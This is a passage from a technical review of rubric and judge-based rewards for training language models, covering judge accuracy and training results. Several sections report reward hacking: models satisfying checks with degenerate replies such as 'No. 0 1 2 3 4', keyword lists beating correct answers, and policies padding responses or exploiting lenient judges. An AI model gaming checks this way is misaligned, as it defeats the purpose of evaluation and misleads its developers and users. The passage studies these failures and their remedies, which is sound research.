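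One experiment combined the checks with a preference reward model. If a response earns anything from the checks, it gains a point when the reward model scores it above 7 and loses half a point otherwise. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a response that obeys it earns 2 if the reward model scores it above 7 and 0.5 if not, while any response that breaks it earns 0. The list of keywords would therefore still score higher than a correct solution that left one out. With this reward, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30, which erased about three quarters of the earlier gain on that benchmark.

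Much stronger models also produce such responses. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the added constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Three judges gave this reply an average score of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's response to the same request without the constraint.

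Yoon and colleagues also trained smaller models in five set-ups. With checks as the only reward, the average IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while the judge's rating of response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had passed the check before training.

Their remedy, CALIF, needs no judge during training. It measures how probable the response is under the original model, given the request without the constraints. A bare list of numbers, for example, is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation. However, rewarding probability directly failed because repetitive text is easy to predict. One model's responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

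CALIF therefore rewards a range of probabilities:

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the share of checks the response passes, and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. The limits come from two responses the model wrote before training, one with the constraints ($\ell_0$) and one without them ($\ell_1$). If $v$ is 0, the reward is 0.

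With CALIF, the IFBench average rose to 34.64, less than half the gain from checks alone, and the quality of the answers stayed about the same, at 4.59. When Yoon and colleagues instead gave the 0.1 bonus for a high score from a 30-billion-parameter judge, quality was slightly higher than with CALIF in both models they tested, but constraint satisfaction was 2 to 3 points lower.

### What is left for the judge

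Some rubrics contain little that programs can check. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, try to match 75 sub-criteria from rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue to four programs. The programs detected repeated phrases, cut-off endings, stray formatting and word overlap with a source. The editor found no matches, so Han and Kim point out that their results can't show the effect of moving criteria to code. A larger set of programs, or one that could compare extracted values, might have matched some.

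*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges check constraints of both kinds. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. People labelled whether each response met each constraint, except where an existing benchmark supplied a program to check it. People had also corrected the checklist given to the judges, so the judges only had to apply it.

Rankings by the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a correlation of 0.609 with the reference order, compared with 0.755 for rankings by people who hadn't helped to make the labels. Judges were worse at finding constraints that a response broke than at recognizing those it met. Gemini's F1 was 0.909 for met constraints and 0.681 for broken ones, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in RLCF, scored 0.840 and 0.251. About three quarters of the constraints were met, so a lenient judge can be right most of the time and still miss most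 violations.

Wen and colleagues tested nine general models both with the checklist and by having them compare whole responses, and all nine ranked responses better with the checklist. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation was 0.395 with the checklist and 0.288 without it. This supports the second premise, that a judge assesses single criteria more reliably than overall quality, at least when the checklist is right.

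Judges generally did better on constraints about numbers and format than on style or the situation the user describes. Peng and colleagues found QwQ-32B especially bad at checking length and keywords, but several judges in this newer test are much stronger. If judges keep improving at counting, programs will add less accuracy, though they will still be cheaper to run and harder to manipulate. The largest gap between judges and people was on style and situation, which programs can't check.

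## How accurately AI judges apply criteria

A judge can agree with itself when it repeats a task, with other judges, or with human experts. Only agreement with experts is much evidence that its verdicts are right. Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times on criteria from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, and its verdicts matched from run to run on 97.2 percent of the criteria. But on more than 3,400 verdicts, its agreement with experts was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.581, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better.

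Even so, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts more than Tkachenko and colleagues did, who are not experts in these fields. On the 367 items they marked themselves, their kappa with the experts was 0.281, while GPT-5 mini's was 0.455. Either many of the criteria take expert knowledge to apply, or the experts followed conventions that the criteria don't state.

An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdicts between runs, but in a preliminary test it misapplied a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only by not asking the user for more information. The response consisted entirely of questions, and Haiku recorded the criterion as met even though its own explanation correctly concluded that the response should fail.

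### Research reports and coding sessions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on much longer material. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with one output from an AI system, one criterion and a human verdict. The output is a research report in 1,615 items, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and the full record of an AI agent working on code in the other 843, averaging about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4 percent (kappa 0.808). The researchers settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

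The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of met criteria that the judge passes and the percentage of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that passes everything scores 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
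| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge matched people on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding sessions. The human scores are probably slightly too high, since human verdicts also went into the final labels. Qwen3.5-9B, a recent small model, did nearly as well as most of the larger judges on reports but fell far behind them on coding sessions, where the evidence for one verdict may be spread across dozens of steps. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, did little better than guessing even on reports.

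These results apply to well-written criteria. Before labelling, Peng and colleagues removed about 6 percent of the source criteria because they were subjective, joined several conditions, or depended on missing information. One reason for removal was the phrase "most up-to-date" with no date attached. Rubrics that a model writes for training don't get this cleaning unless someone adds it.

When grading reports, judges were weakest on logic and facts. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 on format but 86.4 on logic. When grading coding sessions, judges struggled most with criteria on tool use and project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tools.

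Many errors came from judges accepting partial evidence as enough or adding a demand that the criterion didn't contain. In one item, an agent had hidden instructions to keep secrets and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a payment key, the agent refused but mentioned the rule. The criterion was whether the agent avoided quoting its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly passed the response because the agent had refused to reveal the key.

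AI judges perform much worse on items chosen for being difficult. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on instruction following and put 1,452 of them in a hard subset, where four judges had repeatedly disagreed. On that subset, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 55.7, little better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8, but it was also one of the two models that set the subset's labels. People who checked 160 items from the whole benchmark agreed with the labels 85 percent of the time, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

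### How far people agree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench cases, each consisting of one response and one criterion, usually judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. If every case had two physicians, even an ideal judge could match a randomly chosen physician only about 89 percent of the time, because it has to contradict one of them whenever they disagree. A judge that agreed with physicians 95 percent of the time on such criteria would have learned the habits of particular physicians. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's own judge, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, which was between 55 and 75 percent of the time.

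Clearer criteria would probably remove only a little of the disagreement among physicians. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent. The other 81.8 percent was specific to the case. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused more disagreement than factual ones, but the measures of wording and length together explained only about 1 percent of the disagreement.

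Missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. In the bicarbonate case, physicians might well agree that the evidence on dosing is thin but still disagree about a response if the prompt left out the patient's kidney function. Adding that detail to the prompt could reduce disagreement more than rewording the rubric would, although missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

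Criteria with several levels are even harder for AI judges to apply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on items from seven benchmarks. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical conversations, these judges matched the human label 70 to 80 percent of the time. On the levels assigned to essays by language learners, they matched it only 14 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for individual human raters. On a set of chatbot replies, all three judges were less accurate than giving every reply the same fixed level, which would have been right 60 percent of the time.

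Exact matching understates how well the judges would do in training. Nearly half the essay labels fell halfway between two levels and were rounded up. The judges also tended to mark lower than people, which has no effect under GRPO if they are equally harsh to every response. The low accuracy is still a reason to be wary of methods such as ReVeR that score qualities from 0 to 100, because a finer scale gives more responses different scores without ensuring that the better response scores higher.

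### Judges that agree with one another

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared these judges with Jev, a cheaper model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On all seven sets with graded criteria, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For the chatbot replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if errors were independent, so a panel vote would correct few of these mistakes.

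In RuVerBench, AI judges appear to have shared more errors than chance predicts. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1 percent on research reports and 20.6 percent on coding sessions. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low, but accurate judges make few errors, so chance alone would produce very little overlap. If the figure is the share of items that both judges in a pair got wrong among those that either got wrong, independent errors at these judges' error rates would overlap by roughly 4 and 7 percent. A panel could still correct many of the judges' errors.

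Judges sometimes differ mostly in how strict they are. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges of three research agents and found that they gave the same verdict on 78.5 percent of criteria, a kappa of 0.53. Sonnet gave OpenAI's agent 62 percent of the available weight and Gemini gave it 77 percent, but both judges ranked the three agents in the same order.

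*Agreement Without Alignment* tested the idea that disagreement among judges is a sign of an unclear rubric, which should be rewritten until they agree. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the verdicts. Five judges from three companies applied rubrics to a development set. For each quality, Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that had divided the judges most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. It added clear examples where the development set contained them. In a control condition, the model edited the same number of other clauses in the same way. The editing used no human labels.

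Rewriting the clauses the method identified raised agreement between judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by three experts, from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gain was 0.069, with a 95 percent interval of 0.046 to 0.092. Editing the control clauses produced almost no gain, so the method had found the clauses that made the judges disagree.

Editing the disputed clauses didn't bring the judges detectably closer to the experts. The correlation between the panel's average scores and the expert ratings changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small improvement or decline is still possible. On HealthBench and a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria set in advance. In all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the control clauses, though every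 interval included zero.

A likely reason is that the editor knew the clause was ambiguous but didn't know which reading the human raters had used. Suppose judges disagree about whether a dose of 100 mEq satisfies "about 150 mEq". An editor could end the disagreement by writing "between 140 and 160 mEq", but then every judge would reject the cautious 100 mEq dose, which a doctor might accept.

The experiment is limited because three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models, and because only 5 of the 34 HealthBench criteria changed. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

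### Which changes help

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured which rubric edits make an AI judge agree more with human raters. They used school essays and the instructions from InFoBench, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. GPT-4o agreed more with human raters on nearly every essay criterion when it was given context and three marked example essays and was asked about each criterion in a separate call. For word choice in one set of essays, its rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.439 to 0.554.

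The examples given to an AI judge have to suit the criterion. On InFoBench, where each instruction has its own questions, examples from other instructions made almost no difference to GPT-4o. Examples sometimes made Llama's judgments worse, even on essays. In *Autorubric*, five marked examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on chemistry answers from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. A much smaller language model that other researchers had trained on this marking task scored 86.8 percent.

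Of the ways to make AI judges more accurate, scoring each criterion in a separate call has the most consistent support. On InFoBench, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.464 with human verdicts when each call contained one question. When one call contained all the questions, GPT-4o tended to answer yes to everything, and the correlation was 0.167. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2 with one criterion per call and 70.4 with the whole checklist. Asking for reasons before the verdict added about 7 points in either format. Using separate calls and asking for reasons also reduced the difference between the most lenient and the strictest of three judges from 25 points to 12.

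With newer judges, the effect of combining criteria in one call depends on the task. In RuVerBench, combining them had small and mixed effects on accuracy for research reports. On coding sessions, every judge tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. Separate calls therefore help most on coding sessions, where they also use the most compute because the judge has to reread the whole session for every criterion.

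The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge, but its effect is hard to predict. Telling judges to require that criteria be explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A more flexible wording lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 8.1 points. Peng and colleagues ran these tests on a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items, so the smaller changes may be noise. Still, it would be unwise to reuse one judge's prompt with another without testing it.

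Taking the majority of several verdicts from one judge also helped, mostly on coding sessions. Nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes. After that, most of the remaining errors were ones the judge makes every time.

### What wrong verdicts do to a reward

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30 percent of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 2 percent of met ones. Its balanced accuracy is 84, about the same as Kimi K2.6's on coding sessions. The imbalance is also realistic, since the judges in IF-RewardBench missed violations far more often than they misjudged met constraints. If a response truly meets $m$ of $n$ equally weighted criteria, its average score is

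$$(1-b)\,m + a\,(n-m)$$

where $a$ is the rate of wrong passes and $b$ the rate of wrong fails. With ten criteria, a response that meets 5 scores $0.98 \times 5 + 0.30 \times 5 = 6.4$ on average. One that meets 8 scores $0.98 \times 8 + 0.30 \times 2 = 8.44$. The true gap of 3 has shrunk to 2.04, but the better response is still ahead.

The gap always shrinks to $1-a-b$ times its original size, here 0.68. This factor equals $2A-1$, where $A$ is balanced accuracy written as a fraction. Judges with the best RuVerBench scores would preserve 89 percent of the gap on research reports and 79 percent on coding sessions. GPT-4o would preserve 12 percent on the hard RubricEval items.

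GRPO's rescaling makes up for the smaller gap but also enlarges the random variation in the scores. If the errors in the example are independent, the response that meets 5 criteria outscores the one that meets 8 about 3 percent of the time and ties with it another 9 percent. A response that meets 7 would outscore the one that meets 8 about 15 percent of the time and tie with it another 28 percent. A model trained on the judge's scores can therefore learn large differences reliably, but it needs many comparisons to learn small ones.

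All this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every response. Suppose the weaker response is fluent and confident, and the judge wrongly passes 80 percent of the criteria that response fails to meet. Its average score becomes $4.9 + 4.0 = 8.9$, which beats the better response's 8.44. If the better response's error rates stay the same, the weaker one wins on average whenever its rate of wrong passes exceeds about 71 percent. More votes or more training data don't help, because the average itself is wrong, and a policy in training can learn to write more responses of this kind. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge has this problem, since a judge with 84 percent balanced accuracy could have the same error rates for every response or different ones.

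### Whether splitting the judgement helps

Written criteria usually help an AI judge, and giving a separate verdict on each criterion often helps too, but these are separate effects. Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of written criteria. They took about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had a model make each one worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of several sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric for the prompt. With the rubric, every judge more reliably scored the original higher, and small judges improved most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less.

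The judge in this experiment still gave a single overall score, so the result shows the value of telling it what to look for. The faults were also the kind that rubrics usually list. Real pairs of responses often differ in unplanned ways, and Shen and colleagues found that rubrics written from the prompt alone made GPT-4o a worse judge of such pairs.

The best evidence for separate verdicts comes from instruction following, including higher agreement among InFoBench's human experts and better rankings in IF-RewardBench. But results conflict even there. On InFoBench, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with human overall scores at 0.536, while its separate verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.464. The comparison is imperfect because the two correlations use different sets of human labels. On essays, separate criteria did better than a long, complicated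 overall guide, but mostly no better than two simpler overall guides. Chen and colleagues also conclude in their survey that decomposition is not always better.

Checking claims one at a time can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on whether the claims come from the answer or the reference. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference fully supported an answer, partly supported it, or didn't support it. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. On questions with several correct parts, GPT-4.1 was right 72.0 percent of the time when it judged the answer as a whole with a rubric. Accuracy fell to 56.5 percent when it broke the answer into claims and checked each one, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Accuracy rose to 93.3 percent when it broke the reference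 into claims and looked for each one in the answer.

That last figure partly reflects the study's design, since Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the reference's items. Splitting the answer did slightly better than the overall rubric on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness. It also did at least as well on common misconceptions, where the problem was a false claim rather than an omission.

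Presence criteria list what a response should contain, and the judge looks for each item, as with the split reference. They are well suited to catching a bicarbonate answer that doesn't explain the partial dose. But an answer that explains it and then adds an invented drug interaction can still pass every presence criterion.

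## Whether training on rubrics improves models

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful in training if its rewards produce a better policy than other rewards do. A fair comparison changes only the reward and keeps the starting model, prompts and amount of training the same. The result also depends on the grader, which is the person, program or model that scores the trained policy. If the training judge is also the grader, a policy can raise its grade by exploiting that judge's mistakes.

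### Rubrics against an overall score

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the most successful method, called implicit aggregation, the judge read the rubric before giving that score. The policy trained with rubrics scored up to 31 percent higher than the baseline on HealthBench and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. These are relative gains, so a 31 percent gain on a score of 25 would be about 8 points.

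The judge gave a single overall score in both cases. The result therefore supports the first premise, that people can write quality down as criteria, but provides little evidence about whether separate verdicts are more reliable.

The rubrics also contained information that the baseline judge lacked, because a stronger model had written them from reference answers. To see how much this mattered, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

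| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct overall score | 23.9 |
| Overall score against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, added 7.8 points. A rubric written without the reference answer did 0.3 points better, but that difference is too small to be meaningful, since *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found 95 percent intervals of about 2 points either way on another set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The further gain of about 4 points from basing the rubric on the reference answer is more convincing.

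Physicians wrote the rubrics that HealthBench uses for grading, yet training on human-written rubrics gave no advantage over training on the best model-written ones. The choice of rubric writer mattered fairly little. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1 and 34.2, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no larger than the policy, led to a score of 31.9. The rubric's coverage mattered more. The fixed list of general principles did worse than prompt-specific rubrics, and in another set of runs, keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9.

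GPT-4o-mini was the grader and also supplied the training reward for both the rubric policies and the baseline, so its dual role doesn't obviously favour rubrics. A bigger concern is that HealthBench measures how many criteria a response meets, and only the rubric policies had trained on criteria of that kind. A policy that learned to mention every plausible point could score well on both the training rubrics and the test.

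The advantage over a direct score also depended on the judge. It was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 4.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with the 14-billion version and 0.8 with the 32-billion version. The advantage didn't rise or fall steadily with the size of the Qwen judge, so some of the variation is probably noise.

### The same rubrics with five judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a different judge in each run. Each run lasted 100 updates and used the medical prompts from Gunjal and colleagues. Every judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. GPT-4o-mini then graded the policies on 3,931 English HealthBench conversations. As a check, GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from a different model family, regraded the saved responses of most policies. A third test used only 1,000 prompts and cut every response off at 1,024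 tokens.

| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Cut off at 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 25.7 | – | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 29.0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | – | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average | 30.7 | – | 31.4 |
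| DeepSeek and Gemini, disagreements dropped | 34.7 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, full method | 36.4 | 35.5 | 33.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, changing the judge used in training raised the score by 4.3 points, from 29.6 to 33.9. That is more than the 3.9 points that training with the least successful judge gained over the untrained model. Paying more for a judge didn't help. The policy trained with GPT-4o, which costs far more than GPT-4o-mini, scored 33.5.

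Under the second, independent grader, scores fell by 3.1 points for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 5.1 for the one trained with GPT-4o, but by only 0.7 for the one trained with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini policies had been level under the first grader, but the DeepSeek policy led by more than 2 points under the second. GPT-4o-mini had probably been giving credit for features that only GPT judges reward.

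The two-judge method ranked first under both graders. However, Liu and colleagues didn't report a GLM score for the untrained model, so their results don't show how much of the gain from training remains when the grader changes.

The averages also hide a decline on emergencies. Although the sample is only 132 HealthBench prompts about clear emergencies, all seven policies in the breakdown (five trained with one judge and two with a pair) scored 1 to 6 points below the untrained model.

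### Combining two judges

Training on the plain average of DeepSeek's and Gemini's ratings produced a policy that scored 30.7, well below the 33.8 from DeepSeek's ratings alone. Liu and colleagues then dropped responses on which the two judges strongly disagreed by replacing each one's reward with the mean of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero. This affected about 5 percent of responses and raised the score to 34.7.

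Their full method, RaRE, also uses how sure each judge is. Instead of taking only the rating a judge writes, it reads the probability the judge gives to each rating from 1 to 5. The reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1+c_2E_2}{c_1+c_2},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

where $E_j$ is the average rating under judge $j$'s probabilities and $V_j$ is their variance. Suppose one judge is evenly split between 3 and 5 and the other is certain of 3. Their average ratings are 4 and 3, and their weights are 0.5 and 1, so the reward is 0.67 instead of the 0.70 from a plain average. In the medical runs, the method drops a response if the average ratings differ by more than 1.2.

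These judges' ratings differed mostly because GPT-4o-mini was lenient. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6 percent of the dropped responses. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the response to say that doctors should not, but it argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Dropping the response stops training from reinforcing it, but also removes the penalty it deserved.

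It is less clear that dropping disagreements explains the gains. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide what to drop, the score rose only from 33.9 to 34.2. Averaging the two judges' whole-number ratings and dropping disagreements gave 29.5, lower than with either judge alone.

The results for different thresholds are also erratic. For DeepSeek and Gemini, on the 1,000-prompt test, dropping 5 percent of responses raised the score from 31.4 to 33.0, while dropping 2 percent lowered it to 27.3. Dropping so few responses shouldn't lower the score by four points, so scores probably vary a good deal by chance from one training run to the next. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs.

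### Longer responses and where the test cuts them off

Training with most of these judges made responses much longer. In the 1,000-prompt test, the untrained model reached the length limit in 4 percent of its responses, compared with 43 percent after training with GPT-4o-mini, 76 percent with DeepSeek and 97 percent with GPT-OSS-120B.

The limit on response length in testing can reverse a conclusion. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge scored 20.8, below the untrained model, when the test cut its responses short, but 32.2 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The policy trained with Gemini as judge, which wrote shorter responses, ranked second among four single-judge policies under the short limit and last of the same four under the long one. The short limit penalises long responses even if they are good, while the long limit lets a response earn more points by covering more criteria. Neither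 result shows whether the additional text is useful to a patient.

Adding a length penalty to the reward from GPT-4o-mini cut the average response from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score from 29.6 to 31.4. This run used the short limit, so some of the gain may have come from finishing more responses. Still, the result shows that a policy can keep most of its gain from rubrics while writing much shorter responses.

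### Other rewards on the same prompts

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compared a wider range of rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the same prompts, settings and amount of training in every run. GPT-5 wrote rubrics from the prompts alone. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judged responses against the rubrics and also gave the overall scores, while Skywork, a preference reward model, provided another baseline.

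| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Programs check the answers to IFEval, so no judge's preferences affect that column. The rubric did no better there than an overall score from the same judge, and adding programs to the combined reward helped much more. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, the rubric beat the overall score by 4.7 points but finished slightly behind Skywork. In the RLCF experiments too, Skywork did well on general requests but lowered the IFEval score. Rubrics were useful here mainly because they did fairly well on both kinds of task.

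*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares sources of rubrics using the same research agent. Rubrics from a generator trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences led to better reports on DeepResearch Bench than general human-written rubrics or rubrics from GPT-5. This is further evidence that the choice of criteria matters, but all the runs used rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how rubrics compare with other rewards.

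### Following complex instructions

He et al. trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with RIFL, their method for learning from rubrics on complex instructions. They first used examples from human experts to train one copy of Maverick to write rubrics and another to judge responses. Training raised the judge's F1 against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728. For grading, they used OpenAI's o3-mini, which was independent of the training judge but not clearly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.723.

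On AdvancedIF, whose prompts and rubrics experts wrote by hand, the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. The gain was largest for instructions in the system prompt (the standing directions a developer gives a model), where the share rose from 42.4 to 51.5 percent. On MultiChallenge, an outside benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. The IFEval score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, but Maverick had little room to improve there.

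He and colleagues didn't train a policy on a preference reward model or an overall score, so these gains are measured only against the starting model. Their comparison of ways to combine verdicts also gave uneven results. With partial credit instead of all-or-nothing rewards, the policy did 8 points better on multi-turn conversations, but on single complex instructions it fell to 49.8 percent, almost 11 points below the starting model. Differences this large between versions of one method make it hard to know how repeatable the average gain of 6.7 points is.

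Rao and Callison-Burch ran a much smaller experiment with *Autorubric*, their software for evaluating with rubrics. They split 402 AdvancedIF prompts into training and validation sets and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 50 updates, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, which cost about $12. On the 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. Average response length fell by a third, so rubric training doesn't always make responses longer.

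These figures come from the best of ten saved versions of the policy, chosen on the same 81 prompts, so the true gain is probably smaller. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the starting and trained models, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. The improvement on IFEval was also not significant.

### Research plans graded by experts

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans and asked people to grade the result. The training used 6,872 research goals, each drawn from a published machine-learning paper. A language model wrote the goal and a rubric from each paper, and a second model cut the rubric to ten items. During training, a frozen copy of the starting model judged the plans with access to the rubric. It credited an item only if the relevant part of the plan followed seven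 general guidelines, such as being specific and using money and effort efficiently. The reward penalized plans over 750 words to keep them from growing longer and longer.

Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the starting and trained models for 100 new goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the starting model's plan. They usually found the trained model's plan sounder and better at meeting the stated requirements. But they preferred it in only 44 percent of comparisons for clarity about how to carry it out and 36 percent for feasibility.

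The training judge had missed the problem with feasibility. Goel and colleagues monitored progress with a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, whose marks for efficient use of money and effort fell during training while the training judge's rose. After about 120 updates, the training judge's overall score kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with it. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the training judge to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from update 100, so the result that the experts approved of depended partly on a second judge.

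The human study did not include a policy trained on a different reward. In a separate test with a smaller policy, Claude judged that plans satisfied 12.0 percent of rubric items before training and 29.7 percent after training with both the rubric items and general guidelines in the reward. The figure was 20.9 percent with only the guidelines and 19.8 percent with only the items. However, Claude graded the plans using both the items and the guidelines, so the test favoured a policy trained on both.

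For medicine and other sciences, three frontier models graded the plans in place of human experts, again using rubrics. The overall relative improvement was 12 to 22 percent. This is weaker evidence, because the models' majority verdict on the machine-learning plans agreed only modestly with the experts' (kappa 0.297). The policy trained on medical goals also did better on general scientific preprints than the policy trained on preprints. It may have learned to write better research plans in general, or just to write plans that models score highly when using a rubric.

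### Tests with fixed answers

Gunjal and colleagues reported a 7 percent gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. This gain is important because a multiple-choice test doesn't reward a policy for covering many criteria or matching a judge's preferences. However, they had chosen their science prompts to match the benchmark's subjects.

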